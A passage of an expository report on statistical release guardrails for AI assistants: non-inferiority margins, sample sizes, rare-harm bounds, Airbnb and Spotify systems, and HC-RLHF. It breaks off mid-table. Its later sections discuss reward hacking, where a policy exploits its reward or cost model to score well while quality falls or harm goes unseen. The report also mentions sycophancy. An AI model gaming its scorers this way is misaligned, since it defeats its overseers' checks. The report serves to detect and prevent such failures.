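Drug regulators also calculate two margins and use the narrower. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) describes both. One preserves part of the standard drug's benefit, typically at least half, and the other is the smallest difference that matters clinically. Suppose the support assistant's last major release raised supported claims from 90 to 94 per cent. Preserving half of that improvement would allow a loss of two percentage points. But a loss of one point would add 5,000 unsupported claims and 250 corrections a month. The staff can't handle more corrections than that, so the company sets the margin at one point.

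### Harms that no gain offsets

Suppose the assistant occasionally gives one customer's address to another. An exchange rate, like a weighted score, would let slightly faster answers for thousands of people make up for this, even though the customer whose address the assistant revealed might gain nothing. An exchange rate is also a poor way to handle illegal or irreversible harms, which the company should rule out however large the gain.

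The 0.3 per cent ceiling in the table is for violations that staff can correct, such as an unauthorised refund. If 1,000 requests a month are harmful, the baseline wrongly complies with two and the ceiling allows three. The company blocks the release after a single confirmed disclosure of private data. It can't demand proof that the true rate of disclosure is zero, because no finite test could provide it.

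A ceiling also helps when the baseline is bad. After OpenAI went back to a version of GPT-4o that was still sycophantic, a ceiling on sycophancy could have blocked a successor that was no better.

However, a ceiling can block an improvement. If the baseline's violation rate was 0.5 per cent and the candidate's was 0.4 per cent, applying the ceiling only to the candidate would leave customers with the worse version. Both rates exceed the ceiling, so the company should restrict the service until it has a better version. If it can't do that, releasing the candidate as a temporary repair is safer than keeping the baseline.

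### Percentages and absolute amounts

A percentage limit on added latency lets one rule cover many services, but it needs absolute bounds. Ten per cent of 10 milliseconds is 1 millisecond, which nobody will notice, but ten per cent of 30 seconds is 3 seconds. A team could allow a 10 per cent slowdown, with a minimum allowance of 50 milliseconds and a maximum of one second. A 10-millisecond service could then slow to 60 milliseconds, a 6-second one to 6.6 seconds, and a 30-second one to 31 seconds.

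The size of a percentage change also depends on what the team counts. If the share of claims that are supported falls from 94 to 93 per cent, that share has fallen by about 1 per cent, but the share that are unsupported has risen by 17 per cent. If errors are independent and each answer has five claims, the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim rises from 27 to 30 per cent. A company that considers even 27 per cent too high needs a minimum share of supported claims as well as a margin.

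Teams should state whether the allowed loss is in per cent or percentage points. Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?*, for example, explains a 1 per cent margin on an app's crash rate as an increase of one percentage point. If 0.5 per cent of sessions crash, a 1 per cent increase brings the rate to 0.505 per cent, while an increase of one percentage point triples it to 1.5 per cent.

### Alerts and automatic stops at Airbnb

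A team can set two limits on the same metric, so that a moderate loss triggers an alert and a larger one blocks the release. The support assistant's developers might investigate any candidate that is at least 3 per cent slower and block any that is more than 5 per cent slower.

Airbnb has used a lower loss limit for review than for automatic action, in separate systems. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) describes the review system, Experiment Guardrails. If a change makes a metric fall by more than a threshold, the system refers the change to the affected teams. For especially sensitive metrics, such as revenue, it can refer any statistically significant fall, however small. It flagged about 25 experiments a month, and Airbnb stopped about five of them after review. Automatically blocking every flagged experiment would have stopped about 20 more each month. The figures don't show whether reviewers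 were right to let those 20 continue.

The system also requires a reasonably precise measurement, with a standard error below 0.8t in InfoQ's example. With a threshold of 5 per cent, the standard error could be almost 4 per cent, and a true loss of 9 per cent would then have about a 16 per cent chance of looking smaller than 5 per cent. Airbnb can also raise t for experiments that cover fewer users, so that they don't have to run for much longer. This permits a larger loss for each person affected, which would be a bad rule for safety.

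*How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*, by Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues, describes Safe Deploys, an automatic system that monitors the first 24 hours of an experiment and shuts it down if a metric falls by more than 20 per cent with an adjusted p-value of 0.01 or less. In the year after Airbnb turned it on by default, it covered more than 85 per cent of experiment starts and helped prevent dozens of incidents. A 20 per cent limit suits serious faults that need a fast response, but it would not stop a candidate that was 5 per cent slower.

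### Small losses that add up

If each of 20 releases is 2 per cent slower than the one before, the last is 49 per cent slower than the original, because 1.02²⁰ = 1.49. The support assistant's p95 latency would rise from 6.0 to 8.9 seconds, although every release stayed within the 5 per cent margin. If every release used the full 5 per cent, the latency would reach 15.9 seconds.

When many teams work on one product, small losses can add up within a year. Rydberg (2026) reports in *The Real ROI of Experimentation* that 58 teams ran 520 experiments on Spotify's mobile home screen in 2025. If 52 of the tested changes had gone live and each had lowered the same metric by 0.2 per cent, that metric would have fallen by about 10 per cent.

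Intercom's Fin became much slower as the company added features. According to *A deep dive into Fin's answering speed*, the median time to first token had reached 17 seconds by November 2024, and Intercom had to rewrite much of the system to bring it down to about 8 seconds. Intercom compares the 17 seconds with a median of 19 minutes for human support. A limit based on that comparison would have allowed Fin to become far slower.

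Medical researchers call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep. A slightly worse drug passes a trial and becomes the standard for the next one, in which an even worse drug passes. Gladstone and Vach examined 174 non-inferiority trials and estimated the probability that a treatment that passed was worse than the standard one. The median was 56 per cent. That figure depends heavily on their assumption that 69 per cent of the treatments tested were worse than the standard. When they assumed 50 per cent, the average was 36 per cent. These sources contain no comparable estimate for AI releases, but the calculation shows that passing a margin is weak evidence that nothing got worse.

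*A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, recommends basing margins at least partly on the original drug's trials against placebo. AI developers can similarly compare each candidate with a fixed reference version as well as with the last release. If the support assistant may be at most 10 per cent slower than its January version, and each release is 2 per cent slower than the one before, the fifth release will fail.

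Another option is to limit the total loss, for example to 10 per cent over the year. Dividing this equally among 20 releases would allow each only 0.48 per cent, or about 0.03 seconds, which most tests couldn't detect. It is more practical to let the releases share this allowance and to measure how much is left by comparing the candidate directly with the reference. Adding up 20 separate estimates would give a standard error about 4.5 times that of one comparison.

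The developers need to rerun the reference version alongside each candidate. Comparing both with a third version can also reveal faults that they share. Microsoft once tested a small design change on its news page, and a configuration error removed the search box from both versions. The two versions looked equally good, and Microsoft found the fault only by comparing them with the page shown to users outside the experiment.

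The team should update the reference when the product improves. If a release cut the assistant's p95 latency to 4.0 seconds, keeping the January reference would let later releases drift back up to 6.6 seconds. After a loss, the team should update the reference only if it has explicitly decided to accept that loss permanently. Otherwise, the gradual decline can start again.

### What Spotify's 42 per cent includes

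Rydberg writes that Spotify rolls back 42 per cent of its experiments after guardrail metrics detect regressions. But Spotify explains that this figure includes experiments in which the main metric didn't improve, so the share stopped by guardrail metrics alone must be smaller. Because Spotify doesn't give that share, another company can't use the figure to decide how often its own margins should block a release.

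The margins in Spotify's explanations are teaching examples, such as 50 milliseconds for an app's startup time and 1 per cent for sales. The explanations also differ on what a margin permits. Suppose a change adds 10 milliseconds to startup time, with a confidence interval from 5 to 15. The change passes a 50-millisecond margin under the definition in *What is a Non-inferiority Margin?*, even though the slowdown is statistically significant. It isn't safe to launch according to *Lesson 1*, because the metric has clearly got worse. It would also fail the decision rule in *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics*.

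The stricter rule slows the build-up of small losses. But with enough data it would block even a 1-millisecond slowdown, so the margin would no longer be a loss the team had agreed to accept. If a team has set its margin with an exchange rate, the more permissive rule is better, provided the team also limits the total loss relative to a fixed reference.

### Are the numbers arbitrary?

InfoQ says that Airbnb's system depends on "a few arbitrary constants", and any margin is partly arbitrary too. Nobody can prove that a 5 per cent slowdown is acceptable and a 6 per cent one isn't. But a team without a margin still has to decide whether to release a slower candidate, and by then its members will already know which answer they want. A margin set beforehand also comes with reasons that other people can dispute. Someone who thinks 5 per cent is too generous for the support assistant can question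 the 7-second promise or the reserve for busy periods.

People may still disagree about those reasons. Girme, Miller and colleagues, in *Eval-driven development*, recommend defining the conditions for release at the start and appointing one person to settle disputes about what counts as good behaviour. The team can also check how much the choice of margin matters by repeating the decision with half the margin and with double. If the margin is 5 per cent, a candidate that is clearly no more than 1 per cent slower also passes at 2.5 and 10 per cent. If the result changes, the team should keep the original margin for this candidate and look harder at its reasons before setting the margin for the next one.

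A new team may know too little about its metrics to choose a sensible margin. Spotify suggests starting with a test that looks for clear evidence of harm, which needs no margin, and Schultzberg reports that almost all of its teams move on to margins within a year. This is a reasonable start for changes that are easy to reverse, although a small test of this kind will miss many real losses. The team can set some limits before it has this experience, such as forbidding its assistant to reveal customers' addresses.

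## What evidence shows that a loss is within the limit?

Suppose the support assistant's developers check 1,000 claims from the baseline and 1,000 from the candidate. The sources support 94 per cent of the baseline's claims and 93 per cent of the candidate's. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 90 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 2.8 percentage points to a gain of 0.8, so the true loss could be almost three times the 1-point margin.

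With so few claims, even a serious loss is often not statistically significant. A rule that releases any candidate without a significant regression is therefore easiest to pass when the team collects the least data. A non-inferiority test instead starts from the assumption that the loss is at least as large as the margin, and the candidate passes only if the data contradict that assumption.

The table compares the two rules at the usual 5 per cent error rate. The bad candidate loses 2 points, twice the margin, and the harmless one loses nothing.

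| Claims checked per version | Bad candidate passes "no significant regression" | Bad candidate passes non-inferiority | Harmless candidate passes non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 78% | 2% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 46% | 0.6% | 24% |
| 6,970 | 0.1% | under 0.01% | 80% |

The non-inferiority test protects users at every size, but a small one also rejects most harmless candidates.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated a candidate that slightly exceeded its allowed loss on one of 32 groups of test cases. A rule that blocked release only if there was significant evidence of excess loss released the candidate in 99.7 per cent of trials. A non-inferiority test, which requires significant evidence that the loss is within the limit, released it in 2.6 per cent. With only one group, the first rule released it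 in 92.7 per cent, a lower rate than with 32 because the usual correction for multiple tests raises the evidence needed to treat a loss as real. The excess here was tiny, so missing it would do little damage. But in another of their examples the loss was four times the allowed amount, and the first rule still released the candidate 56 per cent of the time, compared with less than 0.1 per cent for the non-inferiority test.

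### Three tests, one interval

Let D be the candidate's result minus the baseline's on a metric where higher is better, and let M be the margin.

| Test | What the data must contradict | How to read it from the interval for D |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority | D ≤ 0 | The candidate is better if the whole interval is above 0 |
| Inferiority | D ≥ 0 | The candidate is worse if the whole interval is below 0 |
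| Non-inferiority | D ≤ −M | The loss is within the margin if the whole interval is above −M |

For latency or cost, where lower is better, the signs reverse. A 90 per cent interval gives each test a 5 per cent error rate, because 5 per cent of the probability lies beyond each end.

*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) measured how much a model's accuracy changed when someone challenged its answers, with the largest acceptable loss fixed in advance at 0.05. The interval for the trained model ran from −0.015 to +0.061, which passes because even its lower end is a loss of less than 0.05. The interval for the base model ran from −0.288 to −0.135, which fails and is also clear evidence of harm.

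A candidate can be significantly worse and still pass, as in the earlier example of an app's startup time. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested open models after changes meant to make them cheaper to run, on more than 20,000 questions each. They tested for any loss of accuracy and set no margin, so the table uses their standard errors to apply a margin of 1 percentage point.

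| Model and change | Measured loss (points) | Upper limit of loss | Significantly worse? | Within 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, run again unchanged | −0.02 | 0.10 | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit attention and cache | 0.29 | 0.52 | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit attention and cache | 0.79 | 1.10 | Yes | No |

The measured loss in the last row is below 1 point, so a team that looked only at that estimate would have approved the change.

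The evidence is often inconclusive about whether a loss is within the limit. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) compared models that had no training on the task with models fine-tuned for it. The best models without task training scored about 1 point lower on average, inside the 2-point margin, but the data couldn't rule out a gap of 4 or 5 points. Showing equivalence would have taken test sets four to seven times larger, even if there were no true difference. An equivalence test is stricter than a guardrail needs, because it must rule out a large gain as well as a large loss.

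After an inconclusive result, the team can keep the baseline and collect more data. Zhang and colleagues' procedure always keeps the old model in this case. In their experiments on a public dataset of digits, it kept the old model every time because it had too little data, even when the new one was more accurate on average. A team that can't run a large enough test will therefore miss some real improvements.

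### Spotify's decision rule

A release usually depends on several metrics at once. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg published Spotify's rule for combining them in 2024. The company's experimentation platform recommends releasing a change only if all of these are true:

- At least one success metric, such as minutes of music played, is significantly better.
- Every guardrail metric, such as minutes of podcasts played, passes its non-inferiority test.
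- No metric is significantly worse. This covers the success and guardrail metrics and some extra deterioration metrics, such as the share of users whose app crashes.
- No quality test finds a fault in the experiment itself, such as groups whose sizes don't match the planned split.

Statisticians normally demand stronger evidence from each test when they run many, because each test is another chance of a lucky result. Spotify therefore divides its 5 per cent error rate among the success metrics, where one lucky result is enough to suggest a gain. The guardrails don't need this correction. A candidate that breaches a guardrail can be accepted only if it passes the test on that metric, and it does so at most 5 per cent of the time, however many other guardrails there are.

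More guardrails make it harder for a good candidate to pass. If each test has 80 per cent power (it passes a harmless candidate 80 per cent of the time) and the metrics are independent, a harmless candidate has a 33 per cent chance of passing five guardrails and an 11 per cent chance of passing ten. Spotify therefore also divides the permitted rate of wrongly rejecting good candidates among the tests. If the overall rate is β and there are G guardrails, each test may reject a good candidate with probability β/(G + 1), where the extra 1 is for the success metrics. A further small adjustment allows for false alarms from the deterioration and quality tests.

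The paper simulated 100,000 experiments in each of several settings, with five success metrics and five guardrails. It aimed to approve at least 80 per cent of good changes and at most 5 per cent of changes that had no effect.

| Which metrics move together | Good changes approved, uncorrected → corrected | Changes with no effect approved, uncorrected → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% → 86% | 4.7% → 4.2% |
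| All | 62% → 95% | 5.1% → 1.3% |
| Guardrails only | 62% → 95% | 11.3% → 4.5% |
| Success metrics only | 21% → 84% | 1.6% → 1.1% |

The 11.3 per cent comes from the success metrics. With five independent success metrics, at least one appeared to improve by chance in 23 per cent of experiments. The guardrails stopped few of those changes because the guardrails tended to pass together. The corrections fixed both problems but required larger experiments. The simulated data followed a normal distribution with a known variance, so the results may hold less closely for real metrics with long tails.

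### How many claims to check

For a yes-or-no measurement such as whether the sources support a claim, the number needed from each version is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) / M²

where p is the baseline's rate, z₁ is 1.645 for a 5 per cent one-sided error rate, and z₂ is 0.842 for 80 per cent power. For the support assistant, p is 0.94 and M is 0.01, so n is about 6,970 claims per version.

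The assistant has limits on latency, cost, violations and supported claims. If each test has 80 per cent power and the four tests are independent, a harmless candidate would pass all of them only 41 per cent of the time. To keep the overall chance of missing a harmless candidate within 20 per cent, the team can allow each test a 5 per cent miss rate, which raises z₂ to 1.645 and n to about 12,200. If the team also requires a significant gain in completed tasks, it has to split the 20 per cent across five tests, which raises n to about 13,000.

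These figures assume that the candidate's true loss is zero. If it loses half a point, the distance to the margin halves, and an 80 per cent chance of passing takes about 29,000 claims per version. If it gains half a point, about 3,000 are enough. Halving the margin to half a point would also quadruple the number of claims needed when the true loss is zero. A team that expects a small loss within the margin should plan for the larger sample, or its result will probably be inconclusive.

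### When observations are not independent

The support assistant makes about five claims per answer. If it retrieves the wrong document, all five may be unsupported, so five claims from one answer carry less information than five from different answers. The usual adjustment multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of claims per answer and ρ is the correlation between claims in the same answer. If ρ were 0.3, the multiplier would be 2.2. The team would then need about 15,300 claims, from 3,070 answers, to get the power that 6,970 independent claims would give. It can estimate ρ from a pilot, or avoid the formula by treating each answer as one observation.

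Rerunning the same tasks has a similar limit. *Stateful CARS* (2026) reports 90 paired runs of AI agents from only 15 tasks. When the researchers treated the tasks as the independent units, the interval for the change in reward ran from −0.089 to +0.100. Four of the six variants failed a margin of 0.10 only because their intervals were too wide. Two variants of one configuration moved by 0.133 in opposite directions, a further sign that 15 tasks were too few.

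Repeating runs still helps because it averages out luck within each task. Jarmak saw one coding configuration lead another by 0.054 after a single run, but by 0.0035 after three runs of each on the same five tasks. The interval counted each task as one observation, and the result applies only to those five tasks.

Whether to sample prompts or training runs also depends on the claim. A team releasing one model can test that model on many prompts, but a team claiming that its training method is harmless needs to test models from several training runs, because another run might turn out differently. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) uses five training runs and bases each non-inferiority verdict on the lower end of a 95 per cent interval. With five runs, that end lies 2.78 standard errors below the estimate, compared with 1.96 in a large sample.

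### Harms too rare to see

The assistant's violation rate must not exceed 0.3 per cent of harmful requests. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If n trials produce no violations, we can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.3 per cent takes 1,000 trials with no violations.

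Few acceptable candidates would get through 1,000 trials without a violation. A candidate with the baseline's violation rate of 0.2 per cent has a 14 per cent chance of doing so. A longer test can allow some violations and still show that the rate is below the ceiling.

| Trials | Most violations allowed | Chance that a candidate with a 0.2% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 14% |
| 3,060 | 4 | 27% |
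| 5,650 | 10 | 42% |
| 16,300 | 37 | 81% |

The assistant receives about 1,000 harmful requests a month, so collecting 16,300 would take more than 16 months. The team therefore has to write or generate most of its test prompts, and the bound applies to prompts like those. If real users find attacks that the team didn't think of, the true rate could be higher. A safer candidate needs a much shorter test, since one with a true rate of 0.1 per cent would pass the 3,060-trial test about 80 per cent of the time.

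The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every violation. If it catches 60 per cent of them, 1,000 clean verdicts show only that the true rate is below 0.5 per cent.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a search for new types of failure in about 700,000 samples. Even with that many, the researchers could rule out only types that occur in more than 0.00286 per cent of samples. A type at that rate would appear 20 times on average. The researchers looked for types that appeared at least ten times, and there is about a 0.5 per cent chance that a type at that rate would appear fewer times than that. Allowing for up to ten such types brings the total risk of missing one to 5 per cent. The conclusion also depends on the search finding every type that appears at least ten times, which the sample size can't guarantee.

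### Testing both versions on the same prompts

Some prompts are hard for any system. If the baseline and the candidate answer different prompts, one of them may get more of the hard ones by chance. Giving both the same prompts removes this source of noise, but only if the analysis compares their results prompt by prompt.

For yes-or-no scores, only the prompts on which the versions differ affect the comparison. Let b be the number that the baseline gets right and the candidate gets wrong, and c the number where the reverse happens. Over N prompts,

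estimated loss = (b − c) / N

and, when the true loss is small, its standard error is about √(b + c) / N. If two models each score 50 per cent and differ on 10 per cent of questions, ignoring the pairing makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times too large, as Kübler and colleagues calculate. They test for a loss with a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which checks whether b is larger than chance would produce if neither model were better. Non-inferiority instead requires that the estimated loss plus 1.645 standard errors be below the margin.

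Pairing the two versions' results by prompt can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed. Suppose 94 per cent of answers from each version pass a yes-or-no check. If the results were unrelated, the versions would differ on 11.3 per cent of prompts, and the team would need 6,970 prompts for a 1-point margin. If the versions differ on only 4 per cent, the team needs about 2,470.

The saving depends on how similar the versions are. In Piccolo and colleagues' comparison, two systems built on the same model agreed so often that the interval for their difference was 1.2 points wide. When untrained models were compared with fine-tuned ones, the intervals were 4.5 to 5.8 points wide. A candidate that optimisation has changed a lot may therefore need a larger test than one it has changed slightly.

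The support assistant's team can calculate the share of claims in each answer that are supported, then compare the two versions' shares for the same question. It can't pair individual claims, because the two versions write different ones. Comparing whole answers also accounts for the correlation between claims in the same answer.

Kübler and colleagues reran a model on different hardware or software, in setups that should have given identical results, and 1.3 to 2.8 per cent of answers switched between right and wrong. The switches in the two directions almost cancelled out, so the prompts that a candidate newly fails are evidence of a loss only when compared with those it newly passes.

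They suggest saving money by dropping questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong over several slightly randomised runs. On one benchmark, this almost halved the number of questions and kept more than 85 per cent of those that later switched between right and wrong. The method suits small technical changes better than reward optimisation, which could cause new failures on questions the baseline always answered correctly. The team would also have to adjust its margin, because the same number of extra errors is a larger share of a smaller set.

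### Intervals for tail latency and cost

The formulas above work for averages and proportions, but the assistant's latency limit applies to the 95th percentile. A bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty without a formula:

1. Draw requests at random from the test data, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. If both versions handled the same requests, keep each pair of times together.
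2. Calculate the p95 for each version in this sample, and divide the candidate's by the baseline's.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the ratios.
4. Take the ratio that 95 per cent of the others fall below. The candidate passes the 5 per cent margin if that ratio is less than 1.05.

The same method works for cost per successful task, with total spending divided by total successes in each sample. If a busy period slows many requests at once, the team should draw whole periods instead of single requests. Piccolo and colleagues similarly drew each group of identical texts as a unit, because copies of a text are not independent.

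Showing that tail latency is within its limit takes a lot of data. Suppose the logarithms of the response times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 1,000 independent requests per version, the p95 ratio is uncertain by about 8 per cent either way, so a candidate's measured p95 would have to be about 3 per cent lower than the baseline's to show that it was no more than 5 per cent higher. The minimum of 1,000 tasks that AWS recommends would be too small for this margin. An equally fast candidate would need about 5,800 requests per version for an 80 per cent chance of passing, or 10,100 for a 95 per cent chance.

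The bootstrap can't supply information that the sample lacks. Only five of 100 requests lie beyond the p95, and every resample draws on the same five. Jarmak cites a study of reinforcement learning in which a bootstrap on fewer than ten runs gave false positives about 10 per cent of the time, twice the intended rate.

### Checking again until it passes

A 5 per cent error rate applies to one analysis at a planned time. If the candidate's true loss exactly equals the margin, and the team checks ten times at even intervals, ready to release it the first time it passes, the candidate has about a 17 per cent chance of passing at least once. The chance would be 40 per cent if each check used entirely new data, but successive checks share most of their data. Collecting a little more data after a narrow failure also raises the chance of wrongly passing the candidate.

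Group sequential tests allow a fixed number of looks at the data by requiring stronger evidence at each look. With ten looks, testing at 0.5 per cent each time always keeps the overall error rate at or below 5 per cent. Because the looks share data, the threshold can be raised to about 1.2 per cent each time without exceeding that rate. Other schemes use very strict thresholds early on and leave most of the 5 per cent for the final look.

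Simulations of Spotify's rule used sequential tests with ten looks to detect deterioration and faults, and a single final analysis for success and non-inferiority. This arrangement also makes sense for AI releases, because the team can stop a harmful test early to protect users but wait until the planned end to approve a release. Stopping early because of harm can only reduce the number of releases, so it can't increase false approvals.

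Testing many candidates on the same data, like looking at the results many times, raises the chance that one with too large a loss will pass. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, each slightly over its allowed loss. Each had about a 4 per cent chance of passing, but at least one passed in 97.5 per cent of trials. Dividing the error rate by 100 cut this to 3.0 per cent. A less demanding remedy is to choose one candidate on development data and test only that one on fresh data. If that candidate fails, the team needs new test data for its next attempt, unless it planned for several attempts beforehand.

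Even with a single planned test per candidate and a 5 per cent error rate, more than 5 per cent of released candidates can have losses at or beyond the margin. Suppose a team tests 100 candidates, of which 90 have a loss exactly at the margin and ten are harmless. About 4.5 of the 90 will pass. If eight of the ten harmless candidates also pass, 36 per cent of the releases will have a loss at the margin. A team whose optimisation often causes losses should therefore use a stricter error rate.

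### A safety test that can return nothing

HC-RLHF, short for high-confidence safe reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes a statistical test part of the training procedure. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, use one model trained on human preferences to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm. The method has four steps:

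1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety-test set.
2. Train a candidate on the first set for the highest helpfulness, while keeping its harm score below a threshold. To leave some room for error, the training limit applies to the average score plus a multiple of its standard deviation.
3. Run the candidate on the safety-test set and calculate an upper bound on its expected harm score.
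4. Return the candidate if the bound is no higher than the threshold. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and the developers can keep the original model.

With m test prompts, an average harm score of C and a standard deviation of s, the upper bound is

C + t × s / √m

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the chosen risk δ. If δ is 0.1, t is about 1.28 for a large sample. With 4,000 test prompts and a standard deviation of 5, the bound would be only 0.1 above the average. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the method returns a model whose expected score exceeds the threshold with probability at most δ, provided that the average score is normally distributed and users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

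They ran the method 30 times on a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, with δ at 0.1 and 1,000 training prompts per run. None of the 30 returned models exceeded the threshold on a large separate set of prompts. Zero failures in 30 independent runs would put the failure rate below 9.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, just under the promised limit of 10 per cent. But the runs resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. Every candidate passed its safety test, so the experiment did not show that the test can reject a bad one.

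In a second experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at five thresholds, from 0 down to −12, and compared the results with those of Safe RLHF, an earlier method that has no final test. HC-RLHF met all five thresholds, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. With only one run at each threshold, these results are weak evidence of how often either method fails.

The guarantee covers the cost model's scores, which may differ from actual harm. The candidate trains against the same cost model that later tests it, so it could learn to write harmful responses that the cost model scores too low. More test prompts wouldn't reveal this. As a partly independent check, GPT-4 compared responses to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. This is encouraging, but the difference is only borderline statistically significant.

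The threshold is also hard to interpret. Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model with the plain Bradley–Terry formula, so its scores have no natural zero. People would have to label responses across the range of scores to find out how much harm a score of 0 or −4 represents.

A limit on the average can also hide serious cases. If 95 per cent of responses have a harm score of −5 and 5 per cent have a score of +15, the average is −4, which meets a limit of −3 even though one response in twenty is very harmful. Developers concerned about such cases can instead define harm as a yes-or-no outcome, have people check a sample of the labels, and put an upper bound on the violation rate.

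A result of "No Solution Found" leaves the developers with the old model, even if a smaller change would have been safe. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how far the new policy may depart from an old one known to be safe. It caps how many times more probable any response may be under the new policy than under the old one. Raising the cap moves the system from staying close to the old policy to behaving almost like the uncapped new one.

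They choose the cap with data from the old policy, giving more weight to responses that the new policy would produce more often. They start with a low cap and raise it only while the estimated harm, with an allowance for error, stays within the limit. This avoids simply picking the most ambitious policy that looks safe, which would favour policies whose harm the data happen to understate. The guarantee depends on correct harm labels and assumes that users and the environment will respond the same way after release.

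## Can the limits be built into training and still serve as checks?

A candidate that fails its release test has already used a training run. Developers can prevent some of these failures by watching the guardrail metrics during training or by building the limits into training. However, a policy can exploit flaws in any score that guides its training, so a score that helped shape a candidate is weaker evidence about that candidate.

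### When reward and quality part

The simplest monitor plots the average learned reward and an independent measure of quality at each saved checkpoint. If the reward keeps climbing while quality falls, the team stops training and goes back to an earlier checkpoint. Wang and colleagues describe this kind of early stopping as a way to halt training before it collapses without altering the reward. Gao and colleagues could use their gold model as the independent measure, but a product team needs human ratings, a judge model that plays no part in training, or a count of the tasks users actually completed.

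Jarmak also recommends tracking how closely reward and quality agree on a fixed sample, citing Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), who describe reward hacking as a collapse of that relationship. The sample should consist of fixed prompts with new outputs from each checkpoint. If the team reused the same outputs and reward model, neither the scores nor the correlation would change, even if the policy got much worse.

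In this invented example, people grade the support assistant's answers to the same 400 requests at five points in training.

| Checkpoint | Average reward | Requests completed | Correlation between reward and completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0 | 75% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 78% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 79% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 77% | 0.12 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 71% | 0.03 |

At checkpoint 3, the assistant still completes more requests than it did at the start, and the fall from 79 to 77 per cent could be due to chance. The correlation has dropped by far more than chance would explain, so it is the earlier sign of a problem.

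The correlation can also fall simply because training moves the policy towards high-scoring outputs, which narrows the spread of scores. If the spread halves, a correlation of 0.45 drops to 0.24 even when each point of reward predicts as much quality as before. The narrower spread doesn't by itself change the slope of a line fitted to quality against reward, so the team should plot that too. The team still needs to track average quality, because neither the correlation nor the slope would show a general decline.

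Jarmak advises choosing the statistic, the sample and the error calculation before looking at a new version, since a team could otherwise adjust them until the relationship looked stable. An alarm doesn't identify the cause, which could be a loophole the policy found, a change in the graders' standards or a change in users' requests. Raising the score required for acceptance is a poor response, because it selects even harder for a score the team no longer trusts. Jarmak has built a rule of this kind for code migration, which withholds headline results if scores stop predicting whether merged changes survive for 30 days. It has never run on live data, so nobody knows how well it works.

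Choosing a checkpoint to go back to is also a form of selection. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each quality estimate has an independent error of about 2 percentage points, the checkpoint with the highest estimate will appear about 3 points better than it is. The team should therefore measure the chosen checkpoint again on fresh requests. Latency can rise from the start of training, so that checkpoint may also be too slow already. For this reason, the plot should include a line for every guardrail metric.

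Developers can also try to keep the reward model accurate instead of stopping training. A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses move away from those the reward model was trained on. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update a small part of the reward model at every training step and give it the policy's internal activations. This raised the win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2 to 8.0 per cent compared with the same training using a fixed reward model.

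The updates use no new human labels. For each prompt, the method treats the response that the reward model scored highest as the better one and the response it scored lowest as the worse one. If the reward model has ranked them wrongly, the update can reinforce the mistake, so a team using such a method still needs an independent measure of quality.

### Why KL divergence is a weak alarm

KL divergence takes little compute to calculate during training, but it measures only how far the policy has moved, so stopping at a set value doesn't ensure that the policy has improved. A model restricted to the best sixteenth of its outputs has the same KL as one restricted to the worst sixteenth. KL is also usually averaged over prompts. If the policy moves by 10 nats on 1 per cent of prompts and stays the same on the rest, the average is only 0.1 nats.

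Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested a more direct warning sign, the presence of any token that the reward model's training data gave no support for at that point in the text. They repeated the gold-reward experiment with an 8-billion-parameter gold model and smaller reward models. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9 per cent of comparisons when the policy's responses had no such tokens, and on 58.1 per cent, not far above chance, when they did. Responses with unsupported tokens became more common as training went on.

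Their training method penalises only the unsupported tokens, and its gold score kept rising at KL distances where training with an ordinary KL penalty had already over-optimised. A fixed KL limit could therefore have stopped the run that was still improving and let the over-optimised one continue. These results rely on a gold model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues' did. A sudden jump in KL is still a good reason to read some outputs.

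### Training with a limit

In constrained training, developers state the limit as part of the problem:

maximise average reward − β × KL, subject to average harm score ≤ threshold

The harm score comes from a second model, as in HC-RLHF. Ordinary training can't handle the limit directly, so the algorithm turns it into an adjustable penalty. It trains the policy on

reward − λ × harm score

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is never negative. After each round, it updates λ:

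new λ = λ + step size × (average harm score − threshold), or 0 if that is negative

With a threshold of 0 and a step size of 0.5, a run might begin like this:

| Round | λ | Average harm score | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
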